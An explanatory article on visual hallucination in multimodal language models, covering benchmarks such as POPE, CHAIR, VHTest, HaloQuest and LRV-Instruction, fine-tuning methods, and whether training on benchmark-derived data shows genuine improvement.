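# Fine-tuning multimodal models on data from hallucination benchmarks

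## Visual hallucination, how it is measured and how models are fine-tuned

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. When asked what a sign in a photograph says or how many people are waiting at a counter, it sometimes gets plain facts of the picture wrong. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reported two lamps in an image with three. Researchers call an answer a visual hallucination when it states something about an image that the image contradicts or does not show. To count these errors, they have built benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images and questions with known answers. Some researchers have then trained models on those same collections, on enlarged copies, or on new data made the same way. A higher score after such training may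 mean that the model describes pictures more accurately, or that it has learned the test.

Some papers define visual hallucination more broadly than others. Huang and colleagues distinguish eight kinds of error (existence, shape, colour, orientation, written text, relative size, relative position and counting), and they include overlooked objects under existence. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) covers only objects that a model mentions but that are not in the image. "Hallucination rates" from two papers can therefore measure different things.

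### How a multimodal model works and where errors start

A typical multimodal model has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content. The connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted image and the question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open model. According to *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), its smaller version joins the vision encoder CLIP to a seven-billion-parameter language model from the Llama 2 family through a two-layer connector.

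Developers usually start with an existing image encoder and language model. They train the two to work together on captioned images, then train the combined model on questions about images, paired with example answers. The language model has already learned a lot about which things appear together in text before it processes any images.

Some errors probably start in the encoder. If CLIP gives two visibly different pictures nearly the same vector, the later parts of the model have little information to distinguish them. Huang and colleagues looked for such pairs in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled objects from 80 categories. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 under CLIP (1 means the vectors point the same way) and at most 0.55 under a second encoder, DINOv2. They wrote 800 questions from the 200 pairs most similar under CLIP, and GPT-4V,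 then OpenAI's leading multimodal model, got 204 of them wrong. It missed 72 of the 100 questions about which way an object faces, 40 of the 100 about counting, and none of the 100 about shape. OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's encoder, so the link between CLIP's similar vectors and GPT-4V's mistakes is an inference.

A second proposed cause is learned co-occurrence. Photographs of dining tables usually contain chairs, and a model trained on many of them may report a chair wherever there is a table. Li and colleagues tested this on four early models whose training data came in large part from COCO. On average, between 42% and 55% of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO. If the errors were spread evenly across COCO's 80 object categories, any ten would account for about 13%. In images with a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the invented objects were among the ten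 that most often appear alongside one. The two lists probably overlap, since chairs and people are common both in general and around tables, so these figures do not separate the effects of frequency and co-occurrence.

The question can also mislead the model by assuming something the image does not show. "What is the colour of the chair?", asked about a room without chairs, is one such false-premise question. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a test to compare this cause of hallucination with the others. For each image, they chose one object that is present, one unrelated object that is absent, and one absent object that would fit the scene. For a baseball photograph, these were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. The model answers whether each object is present, then answers a false-premise question about which logo appears on the cap.

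On one half of this test, LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly for 94.8% of the present objects, 91.1% of the unrelated absent objects and 54.6% of the plausible absent ones, and it rejected the false premise in only 6.3% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later open model, scored 94.0% on present objects and 97.2% on unrelated absent ones. It did better than LLaVA-1.5 on the two harder kinds of question, with 81.5% on plausible absent objects and 64.8% on false premises. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the text, more than poor vision, drives hallucination in modern models. Their results support this well for the presence of objects, at least in the five open models of seven or eight billion parameters that they tested. But asking whether a bus is present doesn't test whether the encoder captures which way the bus is facing, so the results leave open how much weak visual features contribute to errors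 of counting and orientation.

### Yes/no tests

The best-known test of visual hallucination is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It takes 500 images from COCO and puts six questions to each, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Three of the six name an object that the labels list for the image, so the right answer is "yes". The other three are negative questions, about something the image does not contain. POPE comes in three versions that differ only in how the absent objects are chosen:

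- in the random version, from all the objects that are missing from the image;
- in the popular version, the three missing objects that are most frequent in the whole collection;
- in the adversarial version, the three missing objects that most often appear together with what is in the image.

Each version has 3,000 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half "no", though some of the COCO labels behind these answers are wrong. A program can mark the responses by looking for one of the two words. Early results supported the co-occurrence account. InstructBLIP, the strongest of the five models that Li and colleagues tested, answered 88.7% of the random version correctly, 81.4% of the popular one and 74.4% of the adversarial one. Its answers about present objects hardly changed, because the three versions share those questions. Nearly all of the drop came from answering "yes" more often about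 absent objects.

Four metrics summarise a set of yes/no answers, and which model scores better can depend on the metric. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) publishes the raw counts for 17 open models. The table shows two of these models on the adversarial version, together with MultiModal-GPT, an early model that answered "yes" to every question in the test by Li and colleagues.

| Model | "Yes", object present | "Yes", object absent | "No", object absent | "No", object present | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
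|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1,402 | 361 | 1,139 | 98 | 84.7% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 1,160 | 78 | 1,422 | 340 | 86.1% | 93.7% | 77.3% | 84.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 66.7% |

Accuracy is the share of all 3,000 answers that are right. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right: for InternVL2.5-26B, 1,402 out of 1,763. Recall is the share of present objects to which the model says "yes", here 1,402 out of 1,500. F1, the main score for POPE, combines precision and recall into one number:

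$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. The third column counts the actual hallucinations, where a model says "yes" to an absent object. InternVL2.5-26B made more than four times as many of these errors as PaliGemma-3B, but it has the higher F1 because it missed far fewer of the objects that were present. PaliGemma-3B has the higher accuracy. In the last row, a model that says "yes" to everything gets an F1 of 66.7%, even though its answers provide no information about any image, while one that always says "no" gets zero. A change in F1 can therefore come from a change in response bias, which is a model's tendency to favour one answer whatever the image shows.

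POPE also tests only whether an object is present. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) adds yes/no questions about colour, material and shape. Two of the three models tested scored roughly ten percentage points lower on these than on questions about existence.

Li and colleagues compared yes-or-no answers from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 with the models' captions to check whether the answers reflect what a model would write unprompted. None of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP said were absent appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4 the count was 5 of 1,445. The InstructBLIP result is limited evidence because its captions averaged about eight words and had room for few objects. When asked, MiniGPT-4 confirmed 961 of the 1,034 objects it mentioned in captions, which is stronger evidence that answers and captions agree.

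### Tests of free text

The other family of tests lets the model write freely and then looks for errors in what it wrote. For captions the usual measure is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018. A program extracts the objects that a caption names and compares them with the image's labels. It then computes two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

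If a caption names a table, a chair, a cup and a dog, but the image contains no dog, one of the caption's four object mentions is a hallucination. The caption also counts once towards the second rate, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Lower is better on both rates. Matching the model's wording to the image labels takes hand-written rules, and neither rate detects a wrong colour or a wrong number of lamps.

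CHAIR also depends heavily on how much the model writes. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description", 62.7% did, and the average length rose from 64 to 91 words. Longer texts give more chances for error, so a model can improve its CHAIR score just by writing less. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) therefore recommends reporting an F1 score alongside CHAIR's two rates, so that a model can't score well by leaving out most of the picture. Recent papers also fix the prompt. *Focus Matters* (2026) uses what it calls the standard protocol, which is 500 COCO images with the instruction "Please describe this image in detail."

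Open questions can detect errors that CHAIR misses. Huang and colleagues wrote questions such as "Describe the shape of the pear in the picture" and had people compare each reply with a reference answer. They also wrote a yes/no version of every question, such as "Is the shape of the pear in the picture a square?" LLaVA-1.5 answered 23% of the open questions and 56% of the yes/no questions correctly. Guessing would get 50% of the yes/no questions right, so most of the apparent advantage of that format is due to chance.

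Marking replies by hand is slow, so many researchers use another language model to do it. Khayatan and colleagues do this for their false-premise questions, where the model marks whether each reply denies the premise or goes along with it. This makes large tests practical, but the marking model's mistakes affect the score. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that no single measure of faithfulness to the image has become standard.

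*Staying VIGILant* (2026) reports that the strongest models' scores on POPE have begun to saturate, which makes it hard to tell those models apart with this test. Models still make many errors on newer tests. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports general hallucination rates above 20% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside its networks. Training runs the model on some examples, computes a loss (a number that is high when the output is far from what the trainer wants), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these shifts. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

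The number of epochs and the learning rate both matter when the training set is small. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 960 questions for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000004, which took 18 minutes on a single graphics processor. Of the values they tried, one epoch best preserved the model's score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning. More epochs caused overfitting, meaning that the model fit its training questions too closely. Learning rates well above or below 0.000004 gave worse results on both MME and their own benchmark. They trained all three parts of the model, whereas the usual recipe for LLaVA-1.5 freezes the vision encoder, keeping its weights fixed. They trained the encoder too because a hallucination may come from a faulty image vector, which a frozen encoder would keep producing.

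In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given correct answers. For an image $x$, a question $q$ and a correct answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next correct token, given the image, the question and the answer so far. The loss is small when the model gives every correct token a high probability. For the picture with the lamps, SFT raises the probability of "three". It lowers the probability of "two" only because the probabilities must sum to one, and it treats "two" like any other wrong word.

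Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the wrong answer as well. Each training example has an accepted answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$ to the same question. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINER*, create such pairs with small, exact contradictions. If the picture shows a cat and a door frame and the question is whether a cat and a pillar are visible, the accepted answer starts with "No" and names what is really there, and the rejected one says "Yes". They write the loss as

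$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\right]$$

$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid x, q) - \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid x, q)$$

$\Delta_\theta$ measures how strongly the model in training favours the accepted answer over the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model from before training. Their difference measures the progress since training began, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all training examples. The constant $\beta$, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how soon further progress brings little benefit. With a large $\beta$, a small gain is enough, so the model stays close to its frozen copy.

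At the first step the two models are identical, so the difference is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Once training has increased the difference to 10, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73 and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can fall even when the accepted answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops more.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory during fine-tuning and works with either loss. The trainer freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model then computes with $W + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds nearly 17 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Xiao and colleagues used LoRA with DPO to fine-tune four models for one epoch each, on up to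 160,000 preference examples.

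## What evaluation-derived data is, and the argument for training on it

Both SFT and DPO need examples, and visual hallucination benchmarks are an obvious source. Evaluation-derived data is training data whose content depends on a test. The trainer takes it from a benchmark, makes it from the benchmark's items, builds it with the benchmark's method, collects it from errors that a test exposed, or uses the benchmark's scoring rule to choose the answers.

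A training set is evaluation-derived only in relation to a particular test, so the same questions can be derived from one benchmark and unrelated to another. The term does not by itself imply wrongdoing. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training on test data, which they call wrongful, from the legitimate practice of using knowledge about the test's task during training. They show that the second practice still confounds comparisons between language models. Evaluation-derived data includes examples of both practices.

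### Six kinds, from the nearest to the test to the furthest

- The test items themselves. A trainer fine-tunes a model on the 3,000 questions in POPE's adversarial version and then reports its accuracy on those 3,000 questions.
- A training split of the same benchmark. Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), in *HaloQuest*, collected 7,748 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, kept 608 for testing and offered the other 7,140 for training. Huang and colleagues trained on part of their own benchmark, VHTest, in the same way.
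- Altered copies of items. "Is the motorcycle red?" becomes "Is the motorcycle not red?", with the answer reversed.
- New items built by the same recipe on other images. FINER-Tuning, the DPO method of Xiao and colleagues, uses small contradictions of the sort that their tests contain.
- A model's own errors, found by a search. The trainer runs the model on many images, keeps the answers that mention something absent and writes a correction for each. Yoon, Song and Park (2025), in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, use data of this form, with the position of the hallucinated words marked so that training acts only on them.
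- A metric or judge used as a training reward. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, had LLaVA-1.5 write two answers about each image, computed CHAIR for both, and gave DPO the one with the lower score as the accepted answer.

This order goes by distance from the test items, which can differ from distance from the test score. The training data of Compagnoni and colleagues need not contain any test questions, yet their training directly optimizes the score that a CHAIR test reports. They also took COCO's object names and the synonym list from the metric's published code, and one of their tests scores captions with the same object names. If the model invents an object that is not on the list, neither the training signal nor that test detects it.

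### Shared images

Suppose a developer trains a model on captions of COCO's training images and tests it with POPE, whose questions are about COCO's validation images. The captions are not evaluation-derived under the definition above, because people wrote them years before POPE existed and the developer did not choose them with POPE in mind. If the developer instead uses the training images' object labels to write yes/no questions by POPE's method, those questions are evaluation-derived, even though they are about the same images as the captions.

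Training on the captions may still raise the POPE score, since both sets of images show similar scenes and share the same 80 object categories. That would be leakage, which can occur whether or not the data are evaluation-derived. Some benchmark builders reuse COCO on purpose. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *PhD*, built a test of about 102,000 yes/no questions, nearly all about COCO photographs that models had plausibly seen in development. They argue that a mistake about a familiar image can be more safely attributed to hallucination than to a failure to recognise what it shows. Using familiar images helps to diagnose a model, but it makes the test less suitable for showing that a model has improved on images it has never seen.

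### LRV-Instruction and its judge

A harder case is a training set published with its own test and judge. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) published all three in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*. They observed that multimodal models of the time tended to answer "yes" to almost any question, and they attributed this to training data that asked almost only about things present in the images. Their training set, LRV-Instruction, contains 400,000 instructions with answers, both positive and negative, across 16 tasks such as captioning and attribute detection.

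GPT-4 wrote these instructions without seeing any images. Most of the photographs came from Visual Genome, where people have described about 21 regions of each image. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the descriptions and coordinates of the regions as text and asked for varied instructions with answers of fewer than 30 words. For the negative instructions, they asked for three kinds of mismatch: things that are not in the image, things that are there but with the wrong attributes, and wrong facts. In one example of a wrong fact, GPT-4 turned the caption of a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan into a question about influenza cases in France. For the first two kinds, GPT-4 also explained why the instruction did not fit the image, and the explanation became the training answer. Ten annotators checked a sample of 500 items and found 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable.

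The judge, GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation), is also GPT-4. It receives the region descriptions, the instruction and the model's response, and gives two scores from 0 to 10, one for accuracy (whether the response agrees with the image) and one for relevancy (whether it follows the instruction). Visual Genome items need no reference answer, and the model under test can give free-form responses. Three language-processing experts also rated responses to 40 items, and they agreed with GAVIE on the best, second-best and worst models.

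The evidence that GAVIE gives stable scores is weaker. Liu and colleagues ran it five times and report standard deviations for accuracy between 0.65 and 2.46 points, depending on the model. They also write that the scores for a given response always stayed within one of four grades, such as 6 to 8. But five scores within a band that narrow cannot have a standard deviation much above 1.1. Either the larger standard deviations include differences between questions, or the scores moved between grades more often than Liu and colleagues claim.

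Liu and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters, MiniGPT4 and mPLUG-Owl. For mPLUG-Owl, they replaced one part of the original fine-tuning data with LRV-Instruction, trained the language model with LoRA, and kept the vision encoder frozen. The table therefore compares two versions of mPLUG-Owl fine-tuned on different data. GQA is a set of open questions about photographs.

| Test | Original mPLUG-Owl | With LRV-Instruction |
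|---|---|---|
| Own test, GAVIE accuracy (0–10) | 4.84 | 6.58 |
| POPE, random version | 52% | 86% |
| POPE, popular version | 57% | 73% |
| POPE, adversarial version | 60% | 65% |
| MME, positive questions | 62% | 69% |
| MME, negative questions | 55% | 78% |
| GQA | 41% | 64% |

The improvement on POPE shrinks from 34 percentage points to 5 as the absent objects become more plausible. This is partly because the original model did best on the adversarial version, which is normally the hardest. On MME, the new model gained most on the negative questions but also improved on the positive ones, which would not happen if it had only become more likely to answer "no".

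The benefit of training on this data seems less clear in other comparisons. LLaVA-1.5, which had not trained on LRV-Instruction, scored 6.42 for accuracy on Liu and colleagues' own test, almost as much as the new mPLUG-Owl. On HallusionBench, a yes/no test of reasoning about images, LLaVA-1.5 got 15% of the negative questions right, compared with 47% for the new mPLUG-Owl, but it was slightly ahead on the positive questions, with 92% against 88%.

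Liu and colleagues also varied the mix of positive and negative instructions and tested the results with yes/no questions. When trained only on positive instructions, the model got every positive question right but less than 10% of the negative ones. When trained only on negative instructions, it got 10% of the positive questions right and at least 90% of the negative ones. An equal mix gave 92% on the positive questions and at least 80% on the negative ones. The mix of training instructions alone can therefore make a model answer almost always yes or almost always no, whatever the images show.

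LRV-Instruction is evaluation-derived in relation to its own test. Liu and colleagues picked the 1,000 test items at random from the same pool as the training data, then checked and edited them by hand. They sampled items rather than images, and GPT-4 had written many items for each image, so most test photographs probably appear in the training data too. GAVIE played no part in the training, but it uses GPT-4 to grade the test answers, and GPT-4 also wrote the training answers from the same kind of image description. A model that has learned to answer as GPT-4 does may score higher for that alone. The data are not evaluation-derived in relation to POPE and GQA, so the gains there are better evidence than the gain on the paper's own test.

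Negative instructions have since become a standard remedy for hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists tuning on positive and negative instructions among the training approaches, along with several later datasets built for the same purpose. Many newer methods train on preferences between answers. *DreamRealm* (2026) describes one that contrasts faithful and hallucinated versions of a response and another that builds its preference data from model feedback. It argues that such methods focus mostly on correcting the answer and too little on the image.

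LRV-Instruction's first author has moved in a similar direction. His dissertation, *Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025), presents the dataset alongside Eagle, a model that combines several vision encoders, and reports that it is important to train the encoders rather than freeze them. Liu also warns that instructions GPT-4 writes without access to the image may contain invented objects. He is referring to LLaVA's training data, but GPT-4 wrote LRV-Instruction without seeing the images either.

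### The argument in five premises

The argument for training on evaluation-derived data needs five premises. Four are about the model, and the fifth is about the evidence. If the fifth is false, the model may well have improved, but nobody can show it. How hard each premise is to defend depends on the kind of data. Developers who train on the test items need a different test. If they instead build new items by the same method, they can keep the original test, but they must explain why success on it reflects more than familiarity with the format.

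1. The items mark real weaknesses. When a model fails a benchmark question, it must be doing something badly that also matters outside the benchmark. The difficulty is that a low score can come largely from a habit of saying "yes": when Liu, Fu and colleagues ranked models by their score on PhD and by how often they said "yes", the two rankings were almost exact opposites, with a correlation of −0.99.

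2. The weaknesses can be trained away. Some improvement is clearly possible. When Wang and colleagues added HaloQuest's training questions to the fine-tuning data of BLIP2, an early multimodal model, its accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 11.2% to 33.9%. But if the vision encoder loses a detail, as Liu notes even the most powerful ones may, correct answers can teach the language model only to guess better.

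3. What the model learns reaches beyond the items. A model that has learned not to report absent chairs should also stop inventing forks, and it should do so in captions as well as in yes/no answers. Against this, *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that learn business tasks, warns that when training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, improvement may reflect nothing more than reuse of a template.

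4. Nothing else gets worse. The trained model should still describe images fully and answer ordinary questions as well as before. Yet a model can hallucinate less by mentioning less: on AMBER, a benchmark that scores image descriptions, the method of Compagnoni and colleagues cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with an invented object from 35.0% to 14.7%, while the share of the objects present that it mentioned fell from 51.7% to 46.6%.

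5. A clean test remains to show the improvement. Whoever trains on one part of a benchmark needs another part, or another benchmark, that the training has not touched. Removing exact copies may not be enough to secure this, because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out, test content can also get through in items from a shared source, in near-duplicates, in datasets derived from the benchmark, and in repeated scoring against the same held-out set.

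## Training on a benchmark's own questions

Researchers can train on a benchmark and still test with it if they hold out some of its questions. Huang and colleagues did this with VHTest, and Wang and colleagues did it with HaloQuest. In both experiments, the trained models did better on the held-out questions. The gains on HaloQuest were large, but the gain on VHTest was 16 more correct answers out of 240, which could be chance.

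### How VHTest was built

Huang and colleagues began with the pairs of COCO photographs described earlier, which have nearly the same vector in CLIP but not in DINOv2. GPT-4V answered most of their questions about these pairs correctly, so the questions alone would have made a weak test. Models might also have seen COCO's images in training. Huang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4V's errors as the basis for new, harder images.

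For each of the eight kinds of error, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4V ten examples, one at a time. Each example contained an image, a question, a wrong answer and a note of the mistake. They asked GPT-4V to explain the likely cause and how to make more images that would trigger the same mistake, and then to condense the ten explanations into one paragraph. The paragraph on orientation, for instance, lists overlapping objects, busy backgrounds and groups of objects that face different ways. They had only eight real errors for colour, two for relative size and none for shape, so they filled the gaps with hypothetical wrong answers. The paragraph on shape therefore describes mistakes that GPT-4V had not made.

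DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, then produced new images from these paragraphs. A person picked an object in each image, put its name into a template such as "Describe the shape of [object] in the picture", and wrote the correct answer. The person discarded any image that allowed no question with a clear answer. This gave 150 items for each kind of error, 1,200 in all, and took about 300 hours of human work. The yes/no version of the benchmark has as many yes answers as no answers. Four people who independently answered 100 of the yes/no questions agreed almost perfectly, so ambiguous questions are probably rare.

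The new items were much harder. GPT-4V's accuracy was 74.5% on the COCO questions and 38.3% on VHTest, and its accuracy on shape questions fell from 100% to 48.7%. But the instructions to DALL-E 3 were written to produce images that would make models answer wrongly, so a low VHTest score doesn't estimate how often a model errs on ordinary photographs.

One small experiment supports basing items on real errors. Huang and colleagues made ten counting items from three questions that GPT-4V answered incorrectly and ten from three that it answered correctly. Three models averaged 20% on the items made from errors and 50% on the others. With ten items in each group, the result is only suggestive.

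*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) presents VHTest's synthetic images as a response to limited image diversity and possible data leakage. Freshly generated images do solve the problem of models that have already seen the test pictures. They do less to separate a training split from a test split. Within each kind of error, both splits come from one generator, one descriptive paragraph and a handful of question templates. Counting has a single template, and so does reading text. The held-out items therefore test whether a model has improved on new pictures of the same sort, with questions in almost the same words. (VHTest later became source material itself, as one of three test sets that *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* enlarges.)

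### The fine-tuning experiment

Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 120 open questions of each kind and kept 30 of each for testing. To choose the test questions, they split the questions of each kind at random 100 times and used the split on which the untrained model's accuracy was closest to its accuracy on the full set. This made the test set about as hard as the whole benchmark, and its selection did not depend on the trained model's answers.

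Huang and colleagues trained the model in the short run described earlier, for one epoch with no part of it frozen. Short training answers can teach a model to give short answers to everything, so they first changed two kinds of training item. They used GPT-4 to rewrite the bare numbers in the counting answers as sentences. They added an instruction to the position questions that asked for a single word or phrase, so that the model would link short answers to that instruction.

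The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the published accuracies. Each kind has 30 test items, except that the yes/no scores for shape are consistent with 26 items but not with 30.

| Kind of error | Open questions, before | Open questions, after | Yes/no, before | Yes/no, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 7 | 8 | 19 | 18 |
| Shape | 5 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Colour | 8 | 8 | 22 | 21 |
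| Orientation | 4 | 5 | 15 | 17 |
| Written text | 4 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Relative size | 11 | 11 | 17 | 21 |
| Relative position | 10 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Counting | 6 | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| Total correct | 55 | 71 | 132 | 139 |
| Published average accuracy | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.557 | 0.588 |

On the open questions, 11 of the 16 additional correct answers were about shape or position. Scores for colour and relative size did not change. In one example, the original model described a banana as heart-shaped, and the trained model correctly described it as curved.

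The gain on position is harder to interpret. Every template for these questions has two possible answers, such as "Which one is on the left, [object A] or [object B]?", so guessing would get about 15 of the 30 right. The original model got 10 and the trained model 16. Training may have removed a tendency that led to wrong answers without making the model any better at judging position. The yes/no score on position, which stayed at 21, fits this reading. On relative size, the trained model got four more yes/no questions right but did no better on the open questions. If the model had become better at judging position or size, its scores should have risen in both formats, though with 30 items per kind a difference of four or five can easily be chance.

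### How certain the gain is

Suppose first that the two scores on the open questions came from separate random samples of 240 items. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is then

$$0.067 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.229 \times 0.771}{240} + \frac{0.296 \times 0.704}{240}} = 0.067 \pm 0.078$$

or from about −0.01 to 0.15. The data would be compatible with a gain twice as large as the published one and also with no gain at all.

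This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both versions of the model answered the same 240 questions. McNemar's test makes use of that by counting only the items on which the verdict changed. Let $b$ be the number of items that went from wrong to right and $c$ the number that went from right to wrong. The totals show that $b - c = 16$, so the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{256}{b+c}$$

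A net gain of 16 items is significant at the 5% level (a test statistic above 3.84) only if fewer than 67 items changed verdict. If training corrected 20 answers and spoiled 4, the gain is very unlikely to be chance. If it corrected 45 and spoiled 29, the same net gain is not significant. A stricter version of the test, which corrects for small counts, requires that no more than 58 items changed.

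Huang and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed. If the two models' successes were unrelated, about 93 of the 240 verdicts would have changed. One epoch at a low learning rate probably left many answers as they were, so a count below 67 is plausible, but the published totals are not enough to confirm it. The yes/no result is weaker still, because its net gain of seven would be significant only if fewer than 13 verdicts changed.

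Huang and colleagues also used the yes/no test items, along with MME, to compare training settings, because a program can mark them. Besides the epochs and learning rates described earlier, they varied which of three parts of the model to train, and training all three gave the best overall results. These comparisons are sensible, but if they guided the choice of final settings, the yes/no and MME scores are slightly too favourable. The scores on the open questions may be affected too, since the yes/no items were converted from those questions.

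### "Without sacrificing" other performance

In their abstract, Huang and colleagues write that fine-tuning makes the model less likely to hallucinate "without sacrificing its performance on other benchmarks". Their evidence is three scores:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, average F1 over its three versions | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| MME Perception (maximum 2,000) | 1531.3 | 1556.6 |
| MME Cognition (maximum 800) | 295.4 | 288.2 |

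MME Perception rose by 1.7% and MME Cognition fell by 2.4%. Huang and colleagues reasonably call the results comparable, and a large loss of general ability looks unlikely. But they don't report how much the scores vary across repeated training runs, so these figures are as consistent with a small loss as with none.

POPE matters more here than MME because it measures hallucination, and it is the only such test in the experiment that Huang and colleagues did not build themselves. The model's score on it fell by 1.1 points, which may also be due to chance. Even so, all the evidence that the model hallucinates less comes from items made by the same method as the training data. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues report that FINER-Tuning improved scores on eight existing sets of hallucination tests as well as on their own.

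### A follow-up that cannot be used as evidence

*Grounded Visual Factualization* (Morbiato, Romano and Persona, 2025) claims a larger gain on the same held-out items, which would strengthen the case for this kind of training. Its method adds structured facts to VHTest's training questions. For a picture of two apples, the added fact would state that the count is two. The method also includes questions with false details for the model to correct, and an extra loss for answers that contradict the facts. The paper reports an average accuracy of 0.336 on the open questions, compared with 0.296 for ordinary fine-tuning.

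There are strong reasons not to rely on this number. Morbiato and colleagues "anticipate" a training time of about 18 to 25 minutes, which they would have measured if they had run the training. Their introduction also refers to "our fabricated experimental results". Whatever the explanation for that wording, some of the scores are impossible. They state that each kind of error has 30 test items, but no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives the accuracies they report of 0.310, 0.380 and 0.580. Their figures for ordinary fine-tuning match those of Huang and colleagues to the last digit, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. The extra loss is also technically flawed because it counts contradictions in the finished answer, and such a count gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

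The paper's public record lists one version, from November 2025, and no withdrawal. The VHTest result therefore still has no credible replication.

### HaloQuest

The HaloQuest experiment has a larger test set, more than seven times as much training data and four models instead of one. Wang and colleagues, from Columbia University and Google DeepMind, presented it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. It contains three kinds of question:

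- false-premise questions, such as one about the colour of a flag on a building that has no flag;
- questions with insufficient context, such as how many wheels are on the far side of a camper van;
- visually challenging questions, which do have an answer in the image, such as the last letter on a sign.

Some of the images are real photographs from the Open Images collection, and the rest are synthetic pictures from online galleries of the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Annotators kept images that were unusual but still understandable, such as one of a golden retriever in a cape made of newspaper.

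Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write one question about something relevant to each scene that the image cannot answer, and another about a small visible detail with a clear answer. Language models generated more questions by breaking a long machine-written caption into single statements, which people marked as true or false, and then turning each marked statement into a question with an answer. Finally, strong question-answering models attempted the questions, and annotators removed or rewrote those that seemed too easy.

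The 7,140 training questions cover 2,782 images, and the 608 test questions cover 375. No image appears in both sets, because the whole dataset has 3,157 different images, which is the sum of the two. This separation is cleaner than in LRV-Instruction, whose test questions are probably about photographs that also appear in its training data. However, the training and test questions were still written in the same way.

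Models give free-form answers, which both human raters and a program called Auto-Eval mark. Auto-Eval uses Gemini, Google's language model, to state the main point of the model's answer and of the reference answer, then decides whether the two agree. Its verdicts matched the human raters' for 95.3% of answers. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a newer test of false premises, uses the same procedure.

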